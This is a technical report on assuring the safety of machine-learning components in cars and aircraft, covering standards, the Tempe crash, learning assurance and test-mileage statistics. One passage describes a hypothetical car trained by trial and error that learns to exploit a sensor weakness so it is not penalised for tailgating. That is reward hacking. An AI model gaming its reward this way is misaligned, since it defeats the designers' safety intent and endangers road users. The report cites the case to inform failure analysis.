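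#### AI in IEC 61508

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 addressed AI in one line of a table. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineer's blog post from about 2018, that edition makes no recommendation for or against AI at SIL 1 and does not recommend it at any higher level. A firm can still use a technique that is not recommended if it can justify the choice to its assessor. TR 5469 gives the line's full name as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The line seems to have been about programs that correct faults in other systems, and was probably not written with pedestrian detectors in mind, but it was the closest thing to a rule that an assessor could find.

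The third edition of IEC 61508 replaces this with a classification taken from TR 5469, which sorts AI technology by how far existing methods can deal with it:

| Class | Meaning | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Engineers can develop and review it under existing safety standards | Apply those standards |
| II | Existing standards fall short, but extra methods can fill the gap | Apply the standards plus the extra methods |
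| III | No known set of methods achieves enough risk reduction | None available |

Parts of the same component can fall into different classes. For example, the library code that runs a network may be class I while the trained model is class II or III. TR 5469 also grades how the system uses the AI, from level A1, where the AI can make decisions in a safety function, to level D, where the designer has isolated it so well that it cannot affect safety.

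The draft of part 1 that BSI, the British standards body, released for comment covers class I and, in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, class II. The new edition itself adds few AI requirements. According to IEC's summary (2026), the changes are mainly a clarified scope and references to outside guidance. Voting closed on 13 November 2026, when IEC still listed the software part as in development.

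TS 22440 succeeds TR 5469, which only offers information. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from the German standards body, describes the first part of TS 22440 as a set of requirements. The third part, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC's comment period on it closed in April 2026. The rail industry is more cautious, and a planned amendment to the European rail software standard, *Railway Applications*, would add guidance on AI for uses that are not safety-critical.

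An assessor must decide whether known methods can make a system safe enough before assigning it a class, so classifying it does not answer that question. A pedestrian detector belongs in class II if somebody can identify such methods, and in class III if nobody can. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on TR 5469, Ladkin (2024) calls it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications.

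### Sorting failures by their effects

The most useful answer so far is to list wrong outputs instead of their causes. Salay and colleagues observe that a fault in a trained component, whether in the data, the network's layout or the learning algorithm, can only make the output wrong for some input. Most software failures take the same form. They conclude that failure analysis from the output onwards is the same for learned and programmed components.

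An unusual cause can still produce a familiar wrong output. Salay and colleagues imagine a car trained by trial and error, with a penalty for driving too close to other cars. The car might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they no longer detect the gap. Few analysts would have listed that cause, but any analyst would list its effect, which is an incorrect measurement of the distance to the car in front.

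A pedestrian detector reports where people are, many times a second. Its errors fit in a short table.

| Wrong output | What the rest of the car does | Hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed: no report of a person who is there | Plans its path as if the road were clear | Car does not brake for the person |
| Late: the report comes after a delay | Starts braking with too little road left | Car hits the person at reduced speed |
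| Misplaced: the position is wrong | Treats a person in the lane as being on the pavement | Car passes too close or does not brake |
| Flickering: the report comes and goes | Loses the person's direction and speed | Car brakes late, or brakes and releases |
| False: a report of a person who is not there | Brakes for nothing | Vehicle behind runs into the car |

An analyst can go on to derive limits from each row. Take a late report at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, with a person standing 30 metres ahead. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car stops in:

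13.4² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 12.8 metres

That leaves about 17 metres to spare, which the car covers in just under 1.3 seconds. The combined delay of the detector, the planning software and the brakes must fit within this time. If the report comes 1.5 seconds late and the brakes act at once, the car has about 10 metres left and hits the person at roughly 14 mph. The requirement on the detector follows from the car's speed and braking strength, so it would be the same if a person had written every line of the detector's code.

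Methods for building safety arguments about learned components use the same step. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, AMLAS, in which engineers translate the system's safety requirements into tolerable numbers of false alarms and missed objects. TR 5469 gives a more general justification, which is that different chains of events often end in similar errors, so one entry in a fault model can stand for many causes. The model is then complete at that level of abstraction, although it does not cover the level below.

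#### Where the short list runs out

The list is short because a detector's task is simple. Imrie and colleagues also studied a learned controller for a small simulated vehicle that must reach a destination without hitting an obstacle or lingering in unsafe zones. A HAZOP study established that a total of about 20 time steps in the zones could put the vehicle's goods at substantial risk. The error in that example is in the sequence of steering commands, not in any single command. Imrie and colleagues found that the requirements on the controller were the same as those on the whole vehicle.

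The same happens in a car whose single network turns camera images directly into steering commands. The network has no separate detector, so engineers can check its outputs for a failure to slow down but not for a missed pedestrian. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage this design, partly because each retraining can arbitrarily change the network's internal structure.

A list of effects can also have gaps. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tested a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Once the detector had classified an object within 30 metres as a pedestrian, it had to keep reporting that object with high confidence in at least 90 per cent of images. The detector broke this rule in one of 100 ordinary scenarios and in 31 of 100 that combined rain, fog, glare and partly hidden people. It gave no warning in any of the 31. Yang and Wang chose the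 hard scenarios to provoke failures, so the second figure does not show how often the detector would fail on ordinary roads.

A separate program that checked the rule while the car was driving caught 29 of the 31. In the other two, the detector had labelled the pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue. The rule covered only people the detector had found and then lost, so it missed those it had never recognised.

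Yang and Wang treat this as a gap in the specification and propose another rule, that the detector must not label a real pedestrian as a statue. But to apply that rule, the checking program needs data on whether the object is a real pedestrian, which is available in the simulator but not on a real road. The hazard analysis arguably already covers this error, as a missed person in the table above, but the example shows how easily someone can omit a row when turning the table into a test.

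#### What the list leaves out

The table has no columns for how often each error occurs or what conditions produce it. Estimating how often an error occurs is a separate problem of testing and statistics, and the answer depends on those conditions.

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in one image out of a hundred. If the misses were independent, the chance of twelve in a row would be 0.01^12, or 10^-24, and an engineer could reasonably ignore it. In one of Yang and Wang's scenarios, the car turned a corner into low sun, glare overwhelmed the camera for about 1.5 seconds, and the detector missed a pedestrian in twelve consecutive images. The glare caused all twelve misses, so they were not independent. An engineer can therefore learn very little about the hazard from the error rate for single images without knowing which conditions make errors occur together.

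### Searching for triggering conditions

ISO 26262 is not much help here, because it defines a hazard as harm from "malfunctioning behaviour". When a detector misses a pedestrian in low sun, nothing has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers such cases. It uses two distinctions to classify the situations a vehicle may meet.

| | Safe | Hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
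| **Known** | Confirm that the car handles them | Redesign the car, or restrict where it may drive |
| **Unknown** | No action needed, though testing will reveal some | Search for them, to move them into the row above |

A carmaker starts with vehicle-level hazards, then looks for triggering conditions that could cause them. It considers the physics of each sensor, past accidents, possible misuse and the road layouts in the operational design domain (the conditions in which the vehicle is meant to work). Engineers fix the problems they find. They also run road tests and simulations under varied conditions to find situations nobody had thought of. The work can stop when the carmaker can argue that the remaining risk in the right-hand column is acceptably low.

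ISO 21448 thus treats the list of triggering conditions as incomplete, whereas a part-by-part analysis ends once every part has been examined. Because the carmaker cannot complete the list, it needs evidence about the size of the unknown hazardous area, which contains the hazards it has not found. If a month of testing reveals no new hazards, the area may be small, or the tests may have kept sampling the same conditions.

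TR 5469 sets four criteria for test data. The data should include every dangerous scenario from the hazard analysis and cover all reasonable variations of each. There should be enough of it, and it should be diverse enough. The results should also stay stable under small changes that a person would regard as making no difference.

The first criterion is straightforward for anyone with a list of hazards, but the second brings back the listing problem. Suppose a developer describes street scenes by ten attributes, such as weather, light, clothing and posture, with five values for each. That gives 5^10 combinations, or nearly ten million. TR 5469 suggests combinatorial testing, a method from ordinary software that would cover every pair of values in a few dozen tests. These tests would find a detector that fails for dark clothing at night. They might miss one that fails only when it is also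 raining, and they could never find a failure that depends on an eleventh attribute. TR 5469 also uses a person in a wheelchair to illustrate how hard it is to define all the cases of "pedestrian", although this case is easy to add once somebody has mentioned it.

UL, an American safety-certification company, first published the UL 4600 standard in 2020 for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires the developer to write a safety case, and it contains long lists of hazards, road situations and engineering mistakes that the developer must either address or justify leaving out. Engineers contributed the items from experience, and no one claims the lists are complete. They are prompts, and their main value is that one company does not have to rediscover what another has learned. Assessors have to watch for developers who stop looking for hazards once they reach the end of the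 lists.

The newest of these documents, ISO/PAS 8800:2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components in road vehicles. It covers component requirements, data collection and checking, safety analysis, and monitoring after release. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full standard. Yang and Wang's procedure combines the two kinds of document. It takes safety goals from ISO 26262 and AI-specific risks from ISO/PAS 8800, turns both into precise rules, and then stages sensor faults, bad weather and obstructions to try to produce violations. Some of these tests expose errors in the detector, and others show that the rule was wrong.

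### The Tempe crash

The fatal Arizona crash described earlier happened in Tempe on the night of 18 March 2018. An Uber test vehicle with a safety driver on board hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was about 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph. It could have stopped in less than 30 metres.

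The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the system changed its label for her several times but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her movement and predicted her path afresh, so it did not predict that she was walking into the car's lane until just over a second before impact. The software then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to prevent emergency stops for false alarms. The safety driver had been looking at a phone.

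A part-by-part FMEA would have found nothing, since no part had broken. Tracing the code to its specification would probably not have helped either, because the program discarded the tracking record as designed, and an assessor would have marked it correct.

Listing the classifier's possible wrong outputs would very likely have exposed the problem. A label that keeps changing is an obvious one, close to the flickering row in the table. An analyst who traced its effect on the next piece of software would have found that a change of label erased the object's record of movement, and that an object with no record had no predicted path. The analyst would not have needed to know why the network's label kept changing, because the fatal weakness was in conventional code next to the learned component, where ordinary analysis still works.

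A search for dangerous scenarios would also have found a weakness, because people cross roads away from crosswalks every day and, according to the NTSB, the system's design made no allowance for them. A hazard analysis that covered the safety driver would have caught a third weakness: drivers stop monitoring automated systems they trust. Salay and colleagues had warned of this six months before the crash, and said that ISO 26262's definition of a hazard left it out because it involves no malfunction. The NTSB gave the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and named Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.

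All this looks easier in hindsight. ISO 21448 was still in preparation in 2018, and UL 4600 did not exist. An analyst working through hundreds of wrong outputs might have spent only a few minutes on this one. Still, the one-second delay should have prompted the question. Uber had plainly thought about false detections, and each step it took against them made a late or missed detection more dangerous. A table of effects lists both errors together, which makes it harder to overlook one while fixing the other.

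The crash is also a favourable case for this kind of analysis because the system detected something. If it had produced no output for those 5.6 seconds, the analyst would still have had the row "missed" and its resulting hazard, but could not have deduced that a woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road would trigger it. Uber could have learned that only by testing the car on such a scene or by finding that its training data contained nobody pushing a bicycle.

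## Controlling how learned components for aircraft are trained

A gap in the training data can create a hazard, so an assessor has good reason to examine how a company trained its network as well as what the network does. Aviation regulators have long judged aircraft software in a similar way, by how people developed it, because nobody found a convincing way to measure how often it fails.

### How aviation assures ordinary software

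European rules allow each catastrophic failure condition to occur about once in a billion flight hours. As with the industrial software that IEC 61508 covers, engineers cannot calculate such a rate for aircraft software, and testing for it would take far too many hours. Regulators therefore leave software out of the failure-rate calculations and control how it is developed.

The usual means of compliance is DO-178C, a standard that RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe wrote together. Engineers first identify the worst effect an error in the software would have. That effect determines the software's design assurance level (DAL), which sets how much evidence the developer must produce. Meeting a level does not imply any particular failure rate.

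| Level | Worst effect of an error | What the tests must exercise in the code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | Every condition, shown to change its decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | Every statement |
| D | Minor, such as slight extra work for the crew | No requirement |

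Suppose a cockpit computer should advise a climb if the aircraft is light enough and the air above is smooth. The developer breaks this requirement into more detailed ones, and a programmer writes code for each. If a reviewer cannot trace a line of code back to a requirement, that line may do something nobody wanted.

Testers write tests from the requirements and record which parts of the code the tests run, a measure called structural coverage. At Level C, one test with a light aircraft and smooth air would run all of this small program. Level B needs a second test, in which the computer gives no advice. Level A needs a third, because the tester must show that weight and smoothness can each change the advice on their own. If testers have covered every requirement and some code still hasn't run, either a requirement is missing or the code should not be there.

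This discipline gives reason to believe that a program does what its requirements call for and very little else. Inferring a failure rate of one in a billion hours from that belief has always been a matter of judgement.

### Why the method fails for a neural network

Holzapfel, a flight-systems researcher at the Technical University of Munich, and co-authors studied a network that detects and identifies runway signs in camera images. They found that several key aspects of machine learning are incompatible with the existing standards. An engineer can require such a network to read every sign within a stated distance, but cannot trace that requirement to particular weights.

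Structural coverage fails more completely, because the code that runs a network is mostly a loop that multiplies and adds, and every image passes through all of it. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, point out that every neuron helps process every input, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage. For the sign reader, one photograph of a sign in good light would achieve full coverage without testing how the system performs in fog.

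Developers train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a small one in the cockpit. The conversion can slightly alter the network's answers, for instance by rounding its weights, and developers cannot tell whether this has happened by inspecting the cockpit code.

The sign reader will give the same answer to the same image every time, but the assessor has a problem because nobody knows which images it will get wrong. Bezzecchi and colleagues reject the idea that a trained network's outputs are random, and they are surely right about a network that no longer learns. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of a committee on AI standards, therefore seems to misdescribe the problem when it refers to the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of AI.

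The EUROCAE committee works with one at SAE International, an American engineering body. They set out these problems in a joint statement of concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), and concluded that the traditional methods were not sufficient on their own.

### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed its replacement through non-binding concept papers, which set out the evidence it expects to want from applicants. The first covered what EASA calls Level 1 systems, which help a person understand a situation or choose an action (Aviation Today, 2021). The second edition, of March 2024, added Level 2, in which people and AI work together and the AI may act under human oversight. At Level 3, the AI acts with little or no human involvement. These levels describe how work is divided between person and machine,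 and are separate from assurance levels A to D, which describe how much harm an error could do.

The central idea in the papers is learning assurance, which EASA defines as planned and systematic work to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The definition also requires sufficient performance, generalisation and robustness. These are needed because a network can misread a sign even when nobody made an error in training it.

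Engineers usually draw software development as a V, with requirements down the left side and tests up the right. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, making the diagram a W.

#### From data to aircraft

The developer of the sign reader would first describe the conditions in which the network must perform, such as distances, weather, light and types of airport. The developer would then collect images that cover those conditions and divide them into three sets, using one to train the network, another to compare versions, and the third only for the final test. EASA's objectives require the developer to define what counts as complete, accurate and correctly labelled data, and to check the data against that definition. A careful check will find, for example, a photograph of sign A1 that has been labelled A7.

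The developer must also document each step of training, from the raw images to the finished network, so that an auditor can trace any version of the network to the data and settings that produced it. This restores part of the old traceability. If the sign reader later confuses two signs, an investigator can check which images it learned from, and may find that hardly any showed either sign at dusk. But the investigator still cannot tell from the weights why the network confused the signs.

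The developer then tests the network on independent data that reflect real operations. The tests must also cover robustness, meaning that the network keeps working when noise or another small disturbance alters an image. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the aim as consistent performance under "all foreseeable conditions". The approach therefore still relies on a list of conditions, limited to those the developer can foresee.

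After that, the developer freezes the network, converts it for the aircraft's computer and shows that the conversion has not made it worse. From here the ordinary software and hardware standards apply. If the developer later changes the computer, it must work out which evidence to produce again.

EASA also asks for explanations suited to each audience. Engineers and investigators need technical information about how the network reached a result, such as a heat map of the parts of an image that influenced it. A pilot needs a short, timely explanation. Where nobody can fully understand a network, the agency expects other safety measures to deal with the remaining risk. EASA (2026), a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, also warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

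#### The June 2026 edition

EASA (2026) published a proposed third edition, Issue 03, in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also covers Level 3 operations, where there may be no human present.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's account of the opening chapters, describes an admission that matters more than the wider scope. By this account EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system, and aims for uncertainty that developers can bound and manage. The agency treats the description of operating conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. An auditor who cannot show which requirement produced an output can at least show that the output occurred within the conditions for which the developer prepared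 the network.

This substitute is sensible but weaker. A sign may be unreadable because a wet wing reflects a floodlight onto it. If nobody listed reflections among the operating conditions, the network is wrong even though the aircraft is within its declared conditions. By contrast, reviewers would notice a line of code that no requirement called for, even if nobody had imagined what it might do.

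### Can anyone show that a network will generalise?

One of EASA's objectives is for developers to provide a measurable bound on generalisation, a limit on how much worse the network will perform on new data than on the data used to assess it. This bound is the closest thing in learning assurance to a failure rate. Whether developers can meet the objective depends heavily on the kind of bound.

The easier kind uses fresh test images. If the developer tests a finished network on *n* images, chosen independently from the conditions of use, a standard result in statistics gives 95 per cent confidence that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by no more than:

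√(ln 20 ÷ 2n)

With 10,000 images, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points, so a sign reader that misreads 1 per cent of its test images would misread at most about 2.2 per cent in use. Cutting the margin to a tenth takes a hundred times as many images. The bound holds only if the test images have the same mix of conditions as real flights, so it no longer holds if the aircraft moves to a snowier airport.

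The harder kind relies on the training data alone. It has to allow for the fact that training chose the weights to suit those very images, as a student who has seen the exam paper can score well without learning the subject. In its simplest textbook form, the margin becomes:

√((ln M + ln 20) ÷ 2n)

Here *M* is the number of networks that training could have produced. For a network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, *M* is 2^32,000,000, and its natural logarithm is about 22 million. With a million training images, the margin is about 3.3, or 330 percentage points. This bound is useless because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent.

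The same formula can be informative for a very small network. With a thousand 16-bit weights and ten million training examples, the margin is about 2.4 percentage points. Mathematicians have found tighter bounds for large networks, but the National Academies objected that the assumptions behind all such bounds do not hold in practice.

EASA commissioned the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) to research this problem and find concrete means of compliance for learning assurance. The European Union funded it for two years, and Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* explains that the process by which a network learns patterns from data also makes the network harder to trust in critical situations. The researchers examined methods for assessing generalisation, robustness and the completeness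 of data.

The project has not given developers a settled method. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, wrote that how to achieve EASA's objectives "remains an open question", because the agency does not specify the tools and processes. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers typically combine extensive testing on varied data with some theoretical analysis. That can be good evidence for a modest error rate, but the margins in the formulas above are far too wide to establish the much lower rates that aviation requires of critical functions.

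### The proposed rule and the unfinished standard

EASA has started to turn this guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains draft detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, which requires aviation rules to take account of its provisions on high-risk systems. According to EASA, the new material should maintain the current level of safety. It sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal will adapt them to particular areas of aviation. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses.

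Under specifications of this kind, an applicant still needs a detailed method that the regulator will accept. The joint EUROCAE and SAE committee began writing one, ED-324/ARP6983, after its statement of concerns. It follows the W-shaped process and treats the trained model and the software that prepares its inputs and outputs as a single "machine learning constituent". From the outside, engineers can handle this unit like any other part of the aircraft, so they can keep the existing standards for everything around it.

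The first edition has a narrow scope. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to American regulators, lists the restrictions:

- The network must learn from labelled examples, and must stop learning before it enters service.
- An error in it may have no worse than a major effect, which means Level C at most.
- Information security and human factors are outside the document.

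The method covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic management, but developers cannot use it for a function that the safety assessment puts above Level C. Holzapfel and co-authors described versions of the sign reader at levels from D to B, so the standard would accept the same network for some uses and refuse it for others. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a designer also cannot claim a lower level for a network merely because it is part of a larger system.

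#### Has the standard appeared?

The latest evidence indicates that ED-324 has not been published. SAE's first ballot, which closed in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited a wider group to comment until mid-September. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. In June, EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development, and in October it listed the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, worked use cases and a study of reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

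The delay affects the regulation too. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA was concerned the standard might not be ready in time to support its rulemaking. The proposed rule and the standard also differ in scope. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), the rule covers unsupervised learning, in which a system finds patterns in unlabelled data. The first edition of the standard does not cover it, so a company using the technique would have to negotiate its own means of compliance.

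#### The American objection

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) objects to the draft for a different reason. It thinks that the standard pays too much attention to how the developer works and too little to the network that ends up on the aircraft. In meetings with industry it has described six characteristics that an applicant should turn into requirements and then demonstrate:

- how closely the outputs match the expected ones;
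- how the network behaves inside and outside its intended conditions;
- how large its error is likely to be on new data;
- how much statistical confidence that estimate deserves;
- how far the output moves when an input changes slightly;
- whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs.

The objection is strong. A tidy development record is valuable for ordinary software because it documents people reading the code and finding mistakes. Nobody can find mistakes by reading a network's weights, so a network with a flawless record may still fail to recognize signs at dusk. But the FAA's approach has its own difficulty, because the last item on the list, covering the whole range of valid inputs, is realistic for only some networks.

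### What companies have tried to certify

It is realistic in the best-documented case. Collins Aerospace, an American maker of aircraft electronics, wanted to use a neural network to recommend a cruising altitude to the pilot. An existing algorithm could do this but needed a lot of computing, and a compact network would need less. The function is at Level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins and the FAA chose a Level D function so that they could work out what evidence to require without putting a flight at much risk.

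In its 2024 road map, the FAA favours this approach. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service, and applies its certification principles to the learned kind first. It also prefers to start with less critical functions and to use existing procedures wherever they are adequate. For a new technical question, it can write an issue paper, which records how the agency and one applicant will resolve the question.

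Collins began with a white paper in three parts, covering the network and its intended conditions of use, the data and training, and the test results. After discussion, Collins and the FAA agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper under special project number SP06883WI-Q. The agreement applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment. Collins still had to meet all the normal requirements for a function at that level.

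Bezzecchi and colleagues say the project demonstrated that companies can certify new machine-learning methods under existing processes. Their claim goes slightly beyond the facts they report, and one of the three, Cofer, works for Collins. The FAA approved an agreement about what evidence would be acceptable. An approved product would show that a company had produced that evidence and an inspector had accepted it.

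The case was also favourable for two reasons largely unrelated to its low risk. First, DO-178C does not require structural coverage at Level D, and structural coverage is the measure that works least well for a network. Second, the network imitates an algorithm that people wrote. Collins could presumably run the old algorithm to get the right answer for any combination of inputs, so the network has something very like a specification.

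#### Why a cruise adviser is easier than a camera

Suppose that the network uses six inputs, such as weight, wind and temperature, and that an engineer divides the range of each into 20 steps. That makes 20^6, or 64 million, combinations. A computer that checks 10,000 a second would finish in under two hours.

The engineer also needs to know what happens between the steps. Suppose that the network is never more than 100 feet from the right altitude at any combination tested. Suppose too that neither its answer nor the right answer can move by more than 50 feet between a tested combination and any point near it. Then the error anywhere in the range is at most:

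50 + 100 + 50 = 200 feet

This bound holds for every input, and it doesn't require a list of failure modes or an estimate of how often each situation arises. It uses two of the FAA's six characteristics, the coverage of inputs and the sensitivity of the output. Neither is available in a useful form for a camera, because there are too many possible images to check and a tiny change to one can alter the output.

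An industry argument for technology-neutral rules fits the cruise adviser well. Ford, a speaker quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, saw no need to "reinvent assurance" and said that engineers verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever the technology behind it. That is reasonable where engineers can check the behaviour over its whole range, but with a sign reader they can check only a sample.

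#### Attempts with cameras

Daedalean, a Swiss company, helped develop the idea of learning assurance in two reports with EASA. In December 2021 it applied for approval of a camera system that detects other aircraft. By April 2022 the FAA had written an issue paper for the system, and EASA had written the European equivalent, a certification review item. The company planned to certify this system and a landing aid at Level C in 2023, then raise the landing aid to Level B in 2024 so that it could land an aircraft by itself in an emergency.

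Those dates passed, and in a later interview with Scerri, Bas Gouverneur of Daedalean still hoped to certify the first avionics with machine learning "by the end of this year". Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal European approvals, from several applicants, by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 list of its recent work on AI contained concept papers, research and the proposed rule, but no approved product.

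Most new proposals are for systems that only give advice. EASA chose ten systems from 50 entries for a competition at its conference that month, and Ryan describes three of them. One helps crews compare options, another analyses safety reports, and the third helps engineers with certification paperwork. The maker of the cockpit system stresses that the pilot still makes the decisions.

### Caution or a limit

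The airworthiness goal is still that a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, whether a programmer or a training run produced the software. But the accepted ways of meeting that goal have become specific to learning, and so far they go no higher than Level C. The law is technology-neutral, so a company could in principle offer its own evidence for a network at Level A. However, EASA has said that it will initially accept no learned component at Level A or B, and the standards committee has not agreed even on preliminary guidance for those levels.

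Regulators describe these restrictions as caution. EASA and the FAA both expect to relax them as methods improve and the agencies gain experience, and the standards committee plans a second edition with more techniques. Issue 03 seems to offer a way to relax them. According to mefby, it would let developers gather data in "shadow operations", in which a system runs without controlling anything. It would also lower the required assurance level by one for AI that makes operations safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failures.

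The history of software certification offers a good argument for controlling how learned components are trained. Regulators accept ordinary software at Level A because they trust the process used to develop it, even though nobody has ever measured a failure rate of one in a billion for such software. Demanding a measured rate from a neural network would hold it to a higher standard than the code it replaces. Learning assurance might earn the same trust in time.

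This argument is weak because trust in DO-178C has a basis that learning assurance lacks. Reviewers can read the code, and structural coverage analysis can reveal code that no requirement explains. Both can find unintended behaviour before anyone has thought of the situation that would trigger it. Data checks and test sets cover only what somebody has already decided to check, and a longer record of doing them well would not change that.

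Experience in service is of limited help. A fleet of 500 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would log 15 million hours in ten years. That would be strong evidence for a function at Level C, but it is only 1.5 per cent of a billion hours. EASA noted in its 2024 paper that aviation's high safety standards were leading some applicants to return to AI that reasons from explicit knowledge. The exclusion will matter more as automation advances, because a system that acts with no human present is more likely to perform functions at Levels A and B.

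Both readings are probably right, for different networks. If a network has a few inputs and imitates a known calculation, engineers can already bound its error over the whole input range, and they seem to need little more than practice and confidence to use such evidence at the higher levels. For a network that interprets camera images, the exclusion looks more like a limit. Lifting it would require a new way of finding unintended behaviour in the weights, or an aircraft whose safety does not depend on the network being right.

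## Setting a numerical target and testing against it

An assessor who cannot find unintended behaviour in a network's weights can still count how often the network fails. Counting failures can bound the total failure rate without a list of failure modes, but may take an enormous amount of testing.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails λ times an hour on average, from all causes together. The chance that it runs for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). After a clean test, either the rate is low or the tester was lucky. To limit the role of luck, the assessor works out which failure rate would produce a clean test only one time in twenty:

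e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3

If a system runs for T hours without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/T per hour, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, if the hand detector on a power press runs for 3,000 hours in normal use without a miss, the upper bound on its miss rate is about one per 1,000 hours. The calculation does not require a list of possible causes of a miss, such as oily gloves or flickering lamps.

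The same rule gives the length of test that a target demands.

| Target | Failure-free exposure needed |
| --- | --- |
| Catastrophic aircraft failure: 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or some 342,000 years |
| British road deaths: 5 per billion miles | 600 million miles |
| US road deaths: 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| US reported road injuries: 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
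| US reported crashes: 190 per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles |

The American figures come from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND. They calculated that 100 vehicles, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. This is the shortest test, because it assumes that nobody dies. A single death raises the multiplier from 3 to about 4.7 and the required distance to 435 million miles.

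Stronger claims require far more driving. To measure a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. If the vehicles really are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, the developer needs 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of proving it. If they are only 5 per cent safer, it needs 215 billion. The human benchmark also changes in the meantime. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

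In December 2025, on a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly and asked why the fleet should have only 100 vehicles. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to decide whether to allow mass operation at all. A fleet of 100,000 cars on public roads is already mass operation, so its mileage would come too late for that decision, as do the crash rates of driverless fleets now in service.

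### Very low failure rates

Two papers published in 1993 made this limit widely known among software engineers. In one, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy on a test bench would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a first failure to 114 years.

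Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also looked for ways to speed up this testing. If a program makes one decision a month, a computer can run through a month's work in a tenth of a second and finish the whole test in 16 days. A flight-control program takes ten or more inputs a second and uses most of its computer's capacity to keep up, so its tests can't be sped up much. The same is largely true of a camera-based detector.

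Another idea was to fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, removing the first few bugs cut a program's failure probability from 0.98 per input to under 0.001. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes, but just finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Its average time between failures increased less than fourfold when testers ran it nearly twelve times as long. Common bugs show up first, and each remaining bug is rarer and contributes less to the failure rate.

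Littlewood and Strigini reasoned that if an observer with no prior opinion sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000. An even chance of a billion hours therefore takes a billion hours of testing without failure. They did not consider the aviation target unreasonable, because for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years it still leaves about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. They objected that certifiers set a target they could not check and then accepted evidence of good practice instead.

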